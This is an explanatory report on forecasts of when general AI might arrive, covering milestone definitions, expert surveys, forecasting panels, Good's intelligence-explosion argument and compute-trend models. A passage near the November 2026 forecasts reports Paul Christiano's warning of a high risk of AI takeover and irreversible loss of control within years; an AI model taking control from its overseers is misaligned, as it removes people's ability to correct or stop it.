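# When general AI might arrive, the chance of an intelligence explosion within 150 years, and planning for space

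## What is being forecast, and over what period

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, that today's systems already surpass people in many respects but are not yet general enough to qualify. They add that over the past decade AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Forecasts of its arrival range from next year to well into the twenty-second century.

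The date matters partly because AI research is mental work. A machine that could do it might help to build a better machine, which could then help more, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this sped up so much that years of AI progress happened within months, the result would be an intelligence explosion. Space settlement could then presumably begin much sooner too, because civilisation would have vastly more research capacity than it does today.

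### The milestones

Much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from people using the same name for different events. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most mental tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in circulation and uses the term for a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, prefers narrower terms in the write-up of its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and keeps "AGI" as a loose name for all of them together. Yet its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has a chart labelled "AGI", where the term refers to AI at least as good as top human experts. Top experts are far more capable than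 the median person in most lines of work, so two forecasters who both say "AGI by 2035" may be predicting very different systems.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as existing once a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. An SAR has to be good only at research and may be poor at other work, such as law. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. For its 2025 model, the AI Futures Project set a concrete test for TED-AI. If placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

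*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, defines two more milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. Read literally, they are stricter than TED-AI because they include physical work, such as wiring a house, and require the machine to be cheaper. Sarma and colleagues point out that an earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used "HLMI" for machines that do most human professions as well as a typical human, which is a much less demanding standard.

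Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks, but definitions differ on how much better. In the AI Futures Project's definition, the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Genewein and colleagues define it as AI that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would do so perhaps ten times faster.

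These milestones make only a rough ladder. AGI in the median-person sense is the bottom rung and superintelligence the top one, but a forecaster could reasonably reorder some of those between. Recent forecasts for each look like this:

| Milestone | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, by criteria looser than many definitions | Median about 2033 | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report |
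| SAR | Likely during 2027, if nobody substantially slows development on purpose | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| HLMI | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues, survey of autumn 2023 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% chance by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Grace and colleagues, survey of autumn 2023 |
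| Superintelligence | 60% chance within three years of the full automation of coding | Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, December 2025 |

The rows are separate forecasts, not successive stages in a timetable. TED-AI has an earlier date than plain AGI because different people made the two forecasts, months apart and on different evidence. The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is harder to explain, because both dates come from one survey. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

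Forecasters can also agree on what kind of machine they mean but predict different stages in its development and use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is widely used in products and workplaces; and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that lag is a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists six different things that people try to date, including the point after which human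 decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually cited as 1965). He made the argument in only a few sentences. With its unstated steps added, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
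2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine is therefore a better designer than any person, and could design a machine better than itself.
4. Its successor is a better designer again, and can repeat the step.
5. The gains do not shrink, and the rounds do not lengthen, so quickly that the process stalls.
6. Machine intelligence therefore climbs rapidly and leaves human intelligence far behind.

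Premise 3 doesn't quite follow from premises 1 and 2, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to improve on itself. It does follow if the first ultraintelligent machine is about the best that people could have built, since a better designer should then be able to build a better one.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds premise 4 implicit in Good's passage. This is the step in which the first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Premise 5 is needed because repetition alone does not produce an explosion. If the first machine's successor is 10 points better on some scale, the next one 5 points better than that, the next 2.5, and so on forever, every machine improves on its maker but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement"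 more broadly, to include processes that only multiply the speed of progress and ones that soon fizzle out. Most of the present dispute is about premise 5, and people use equations to try to work out when it holds.

The argument gives no date. Good separately judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast, which the website SuperintelligenceRecord includes in its list of old predictions, was wrong. This doesn't weaken the argument, which concerns what would happen once the machine existed.

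### When, how fast and how far

The same separation is useful in current debates, which tend to mix three questions: when AGI arrives, whether progress then speeds up, and how far it goes before it stops. AGI could arrive in 2030 and be followed by decades of ordinary progress, or it could arrive in 2090 and lead to superintelligence within the year. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 simulations, getting from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, but sometimes the explosion stalls and the developers need much more computing power to reach superintelligence.

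The question people most often forget is how far AI capability would rise. Growth in a finite world normally follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top, and Ord expects something similar for AI, as do Genewein and colleagues. But Ord argues that if the curve flattens many orders of magnitude above its starting point, an intelligence explosion could be brief and still cover an enormous range of capability. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence. They also warn against assuming that superintelligence could do anything, and say it might not be able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture a star's light. For space settlement, these possible limits matter as much as when general AI arrives.

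In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival and fast self-improvement tend to go together because some of the same assumptions drive both. Self-improvement was at least as fast as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, and in about 35% of those where AI surpassed human programmers in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's makers, is not sure this link is right. If AGI takes longer, the world will have accumulated far more computing power by the time it arrives, and self-improvement might then be extremely fast.

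### How to read a forecast

A forecaster's belief is a probability distribution, a spread of chances over all the possible years, so a single year summarizes it poorly. The published numbers are points taken from that distribution.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 lists ten possible arrival years for a milestone and considers each entry equally likely to be right: 2029, 2031, 2031, 2034, 2038, 2045, 2056, 2075, 2110 and 2300. The 10th percentile is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%, here 2029. The median, or 50th percentile, is the year by which it reaches 50%, here 2038. The 90th percentile is 2110. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2031, because it is the only year listed twice.

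The slips cluster at early dates and spread out at later ones. The median is nine years after the 10th percentile but 72 years before the 90th. Forecasts of AGI usually have this long right tail because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than now, but a missing idea, a war, a shortage of money or a political decision could delay it almost without limit. The tail pulls the median later than the mode, and the average later still, to 2075 in this example. Forecasters have good reason to quote medians, because if the last slip read 3000 instead of 2300, the average would jump to 2145 while the median stayed at 2038.

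A long tail also makes the expected date recede as time passes, even if the forecaster hasn't changed any opinion. Suppose 2038 ends and nothing has happened. Five slips remain, and their median is 2075, so the expected date is now 37 years later. A receding forecast may be a sign of bad forecasting, but it isn't necessarily one.

Real forecasts have the same shape. In December 2025, Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085, though the group has since moved its dates earlier. The difference between median and mode has also caused public confusion. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by another member of the team, explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was preparing *AI 2027*, but the scenario kept 2027 because he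 still thought it the most likely year. The 2027 in the title was not the median of any member whose view the post describes.

Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume, for HLMI, that scientific activity continues without major disruption, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so neither forecast is an unconditional estimate of what will happen. When growth may be exponential or faster, small differences in assumptions lead to very large differences in outcome, and Genewein and colleagues caution that the median of such a wide spread may be of little use to a decision-maker.

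### Why 150 years

The forecast window of about 150 years, from 2026 to roughly 2176, is a choice made for two reasons.

The 150-year window, which ends in 2176, covers most of the tail. In the invented forecast, nine of the ten slips fall inside it. Among the real forecasts, Lifland's 90th percentile falls about ninety years before the window ends. The survey's median for full automation of labour also falls inside it, both in 2022, when it was 2164, and in 2023, when it was 2116. A thirty-year window would exclude both medians and change the question from whether to how soon. Some probability lies beyond 2176, especially for full automation of labour, where half of it falls after 2116.

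The other reason for a 150-year window is that, without AGI, a self-sustaining settlement in space would probably take generations to build. The first person reached orbit in 1961, and 65 years later people live off the Earth only in small crews, on stations that depend on supplies from the ground. A century and a half is more than twice the history of human spaceflight, long enough for planners to imagine a settlement programme in stages, with human engineers doing the work. The window therefore lets planners compare, over the same period, futures in which AGI arrives early and overtakes the plan with futures in which the plan has to succeed without it.

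Trends can guide forecasts for only the beginning of a 150-year period. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will last for about as long as it already has, and it would not confidently extend its main measure of AI progress by thirty years, let alone 150. Probabilities for the later decades have to be based instead mainly on judgements about what might delay AGI for that long.

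## What surveys and forecasters say about the date

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running collection of judgements about when general AI might arrive. The research project AI Impacts runs the survey, and its page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each round goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2023, 15% of those invited took part.

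Grace and colleagues asked each 2023 respondent for three points on a probability curve. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, so it isn't the typical respondent's answer. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 15%, the average is 45%, although the middle person's estimate is only 30%. Similarly, the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 may come mostly from a minority who expected it very soon.

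| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Not everyone answered every question. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for full automation of labour. The 2016 date for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where the average forecast reached a 50% chance after 122 years.

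The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in a single year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, so they don't reflect any progress in between. Only 10% of those invited replied. The survey team thinks staff of the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team samples from.

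### Tasks and occupations

In every round, respondents have put full automation of labour more than fifty years after HLMI, although the two milestones are nearly equivalent. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. One is that only the HLMI question rules out a major disruption to science, so respondents who expect one might give a later date for full automation. But this would explain a seventy-year gap only if they thought such a disruption quite likely.

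Respondents also answered different questions before the one on full automation. They first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction to consider only feasibility and pictured how long employers would take to adopt the machines. Others may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. The jobs respondents named cast some doubt on this last explanation, because the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77.

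Another result is difficult to reconcile with either date. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Yet the average curve gives a 50% chance that AI can do every task, including AI research, by 2047. The comparison is loose because one figure comes from the median respondent and the other from an average curve, but it's hard to believe that many respondents checked their own answers for consistency.

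The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), thinks many of the surveyed researchers made up an opinion on the spot. He compares the result to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". Many of the researchers had worked on computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered when machines would do everything.

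A comparison within the HLMI question supports him. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Both groups were asked about the same milestone, so a difference between tasks and occupations can't explain the gap. The headline date of 2047 combines these two results, roughly 2040 and 2057, and nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

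### Opinions on an explosion

Grace and colleagues also put a version of Good's argument to about 300 respondents. In this version, if AI does nearly all research and development, technology (including AI) improves faster, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

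Respondents also estimated the chances of what might follow HLMI. The median chance of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI's arrival and 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than people, it was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. So the typical respondent did not expect a sudden explosion but considered one a serious possibility. These answers have hardly changed since 2016. The only median that moved was the chance of vastly better AI within thirty years, which rose from 50% to 60%, while the forecast date of HLMI came forward by 14 years, apparently because of ChatGPT.

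Opinion on this point varies with employer and kind of expertise. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the frontier companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly of geopolitical events, gave 8%.

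### Forecasting panels and Metaculus

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts spend more time on the questions than people usually spend on a survey, with a median of 44 minutes for each of the first three waves (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

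The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

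The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The institute's summary gives quartiles only for the experts.

The 2050 median applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel recognises AGI this century, so "AGI by 2050", as press accounts tend to shorten it, is too early. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians of two separate questions needn't multiply exactly. The date is also for public agreement about a product on sale, not for the system's first appearance in a laboratory.

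Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that awards points for accurate forecasts, give a much earlier date. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 2,000 forecasts there in February 2026 averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020, the median was about fifty years away, but the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later in the year to February 2026.

80,000 Hours considers the site's definition of AGI both too strict and too loose. It requires general robotic skill, which a system could lack and still do most remote jobs. The more important flaw for an intelligence explosion is that the definition doesn't require the ability to work independently for long periods or to have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to automate research.

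Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), which defines AGI as AI that matches people on virtually all tasks, reports that in January 2026 the group gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that eight members contributed. Both reports are second-hand. The forecast is odd because it puts 10% of the probability on a single year and spreads another 40% over the following fifteen. One person would be unlikely to produce such a forecast, but an average of eight people who disagree might look like that. In 2023 the group gave about a 28% chance by 2030, which is compatible with a median of 2041.

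Superforecasters with less interest in AI have changed their forecasts more. In 2022, 33 of them gave AGI, as Metaculus defines it, a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. The LEAP superforecasters' median date of 2047 uses a different definition, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large change.

### Named forecasts of November 2026

Several people who follow AI closely published new forecasts in November 2026, and no two of them were about quite the same event.

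The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, but it was doing so within three.

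Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, took the more cautious side in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. The research group Epoch AI had described Erdil as publicly arguing for multi-decade timelines. In the debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, 14 years from now.

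At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, spoke of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes a similar statement from September about a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Neither statement gives a date for AGI, because people could lose control of a system that is still poor at much human work, or could build AGI and keep control of it. Still, Christiano must think it quite possible that very capable AI will exist by 2029, which puts him nearer to Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who expect an intelligence explosion in 2027, than to Erdil.

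Many informed people expect a longer wait. TechBullion reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, put AGI a decade away because he thought current agents were nowhere near general ability. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study in which 69 economists gave an average 14% chance to a "rapid progress" scenario in which, by 2030, AI completes years of research in days.

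The usual technical reason to doubt an early date is that current methods will not be enough. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of 475 researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker evidence for a late date than it looks, because researchers can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 52% thought that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, but 22% thought that AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. These shares add up to about 118%, so at least about 18% of respondents must think both that AGI requires a breakthrough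 and that it already exists or will within five years. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

### How past forecasts did

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but the same people have also forecast nearer events. Alexander checked the 2016 survey's 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay, against what had happened by 2023. The researchers had been too early on six and too late on six, and only once did the truth fall outside the range in which they were 90% confident. (They had been sure that AI would beat the best human players of Angry Birds.)

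The 2022 survey asked the same questions, but its forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than respondents expected and none arrived later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened before the survey, such as the program Pluribus beating professional poker players in 2019, which respondents expected in 2027. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. The order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

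Alexander suspects that the good result in 2016 was partly luck. People may have a fixed sense of how many years away a "hard" problem is, and give that number whenever they are asked. If they always say six years, their forecast for an event that happens in 2023 is off by one year when made in 2016 and by five years when made in 2022. In the six years between the two surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away.

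More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In the LEAP survey on AI research, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed.

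A contest on AI progress during 2025 went better. Epoch AI reports that the contest drew 421 entrants, mostly junior people in the field, and that half of the entrants expected HLMI by 2030. The forecasts below are for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
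| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The entrants did well on most of the technical tests and badly on AI's effects in the world, where they erred in both directions. The most useful finding about dates is that entrants who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. A good forecast of next year's benchmarks therefore doesn't show that someone's date for AGI is sound. Lifland and Erdil could agree on every score in the table and still disagree by a decade about when AGI will arrive, because they dispute how well such scores measure how far away it is.

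Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and their six-month predictions came true in roughly six to 18 months. That's a respectable record for near-term capabilities, but it doesn't extend to AGI. Elon Musk, for example, predicted AGI by 2025 and then by 2026.

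Forecasters can also avoid being scored by leaving their terms undefined. The annual *State of AI Report* ends its latest list of predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction does not define AGI. The report's previous ten predictions were specific enough to score, and had two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

### Who answers

People who choose to work on AGI probably believe in it more than others do, and this affects surveys as well as individual forecasts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of their 170 respondents came from a list of the most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on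 AGI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, measured the effect directly by surveying people at three conferences in 2018, and found that every forecast differed significantly by conference. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them.

Insiders now expect much more of AI than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. Insiders have money and careers at stake, but they also see new systems months before anyone else. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent optimists about the field. The worry is fair in principle, but on Todd's scoring, the groups with the least stake in AI have recently made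 the larger errors. A reader who heavily discounted the insiders' dates for bias would therefore have done worse than one who added a year to them.

### Learning or herding

A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. Good forecasts should therefore shift unpredictably, apart from a slow drift later with each year in which nothing arrives. The researchers' HLMI date has moved earlier in every round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which suggests that they have been slow to take in the evidence. They have still been learning, because the forecast wait for HLMI has shrunk from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 18 by the end of 2024, whereas Platt's Law, a joke among forecasters, holds that transformative AI is always about thirty years away.

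Other shifts in the forecasts look more like changes of mood. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. If researchers had worked out the HLMI date from the skills it requires, the two shifts should have been closer in size. ChatGPT may have led researchers to expect the remaining skills to arrive at about the same time, or it may just have made HLMI seem more real.

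Metaculus forecasts have swung more widely. Alexander followed an easier version of the site's AGI question, whose median started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, and then climbed most of the way back for no obvious reason. It fell again in April 2022, when Google published a paper on a language model called PaLM. PaLM mainly confirmed that larger models keep improving, and was not a new kind of system. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly moved the median. Kokotajlo's explanation was that a striking event makes people rethink their forecasts and talk to one another, so the date of a revision may have little to do with what the event showed.

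LEAP is a cleaner test because it can compare the same people's answers over time. It surveyed 264 experts and superforecasters in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, using a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society. Between the two surveys, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. One would expect such small revisions from people who had already thought about the question.

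The early forecasts also have fewer independent sources than their number suggests. Lifland helped lead Samotsvety and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, another co-author, discussed his reasoning with other users on Metaculus. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus and Samotsvety both attract people with an unusual interest in AI. When these groups all move their dates in the same direction, they may be responding to the same evidence or to each other.

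## Models that derive a date from trends in computing and task performance

To build a quantitative model, forecasters choose something that has grown steadily, such as computing power, estimate how much of it general AI would need, and calculate when the trend will reach that amount. Surveys collect dates without showing how people reached them, but a model's assumptions are visible, so readers can change any they disagree with and see how far the date moves.

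### Biological anchors

The earliest models used the human brain as a benchmark. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010. In 1999 he moved that date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar forecasts that pointed to the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have held up surprisingly well compared with what most people were probably predicting at the time.

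A computer as fast as a brain could perhaps run a human-level mind, but someone would first have to train that mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing the training would take. Cotra's "biological anchors" report used this estimate to derive a date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The calculation has five steps.

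1. Estimate how much computing a brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Convert that into an amount of training. A person of 32 has lived for about a billion seconds, so a training run equal to one upbringing would need about 10²⁴ operations. Repeating the work of every nervous system in evolutionary history would need about 10⁴¹. Most of Cotra's other anchors lie between these two and start from a neural network of roughly brain size, trained by existing methods. A weighted mixture of all the anchors gives a probability distribution for the requirement.
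3. Lower the requirement each year as algorithms improve.
4. Estimate the largest training run that anyone could afford each year, from the price of computing and developers' willingness to spend.
5. For each year, find the share of the distribution that an affordable run would cover. This is the chance that transformative AI is feasible by then, and it reached 50% in about 2050.

The main objection is that engineers need not copy evolution's design, so the amount of computing in a brain may be a very poor guide to how much an AI needs. The highest and lowest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the date depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra set by her own judgement. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times the figure for one upbringing, yet GPT-4 did not transform the economy. This shows that a single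 comparison with the brain can be very misleading, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because Cotra gave that anchor little weight.

The largest known error in Cotra's forecast was about how fast algorithms would improve, not about biology. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander says Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were nearly correct. But algorithms improved by about 200% a year, while Cotra had expected 30%, a figure based mainly on one paper about progress on an image-recognition system called AlexNet. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies what a given amount of computing can do by 3.7, and 200% multiplies it by 243.

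Tom Davidson later extended the method to include AI's own contribution to research, and his model first gave a date of 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s when the figures for computing and algorithms are corrected. The approach has therefore held up better than the dates it first produced, but nobody yet knows whether its estimate of the computing that general AI requires is even roughly right.

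### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached a very different answer by listing the steps required and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and that is already in use on a large scale. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

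| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
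| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but small errors compound over ten steps. If every step had an 80% chance, the combined probability would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that almost any framework with ten factors will produce low odds. They reply that their steps are general enough to cover alternative routes and that their numbers are properly conditional. For example, they expect that in a world close to AGI, people would build chip factories much faster than today but would also face more regulation and a greater risk of war.

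The lowest number, 16%, is also the most doubtful. It depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged 2023 hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to improve no more than a hundredfold within 15 years. With Cotra's figure, that gap roughly disappears. The 46% for chips and power should then rise too, because each AGI would need fewer chips, and progress since 2023 justifies higher numbers for the first two steps. Setting all four at 90% raises the total from 0.4% to 15%. Removing the requirement for robots, which AI does not need to do AI research, raises it to 25%. The "less than 1%" estimate therefore results mostly from four disputed inputs and a very demanding definition.

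### METR's time horizon

Most recent models extrapolate trends in what AI can do. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate.

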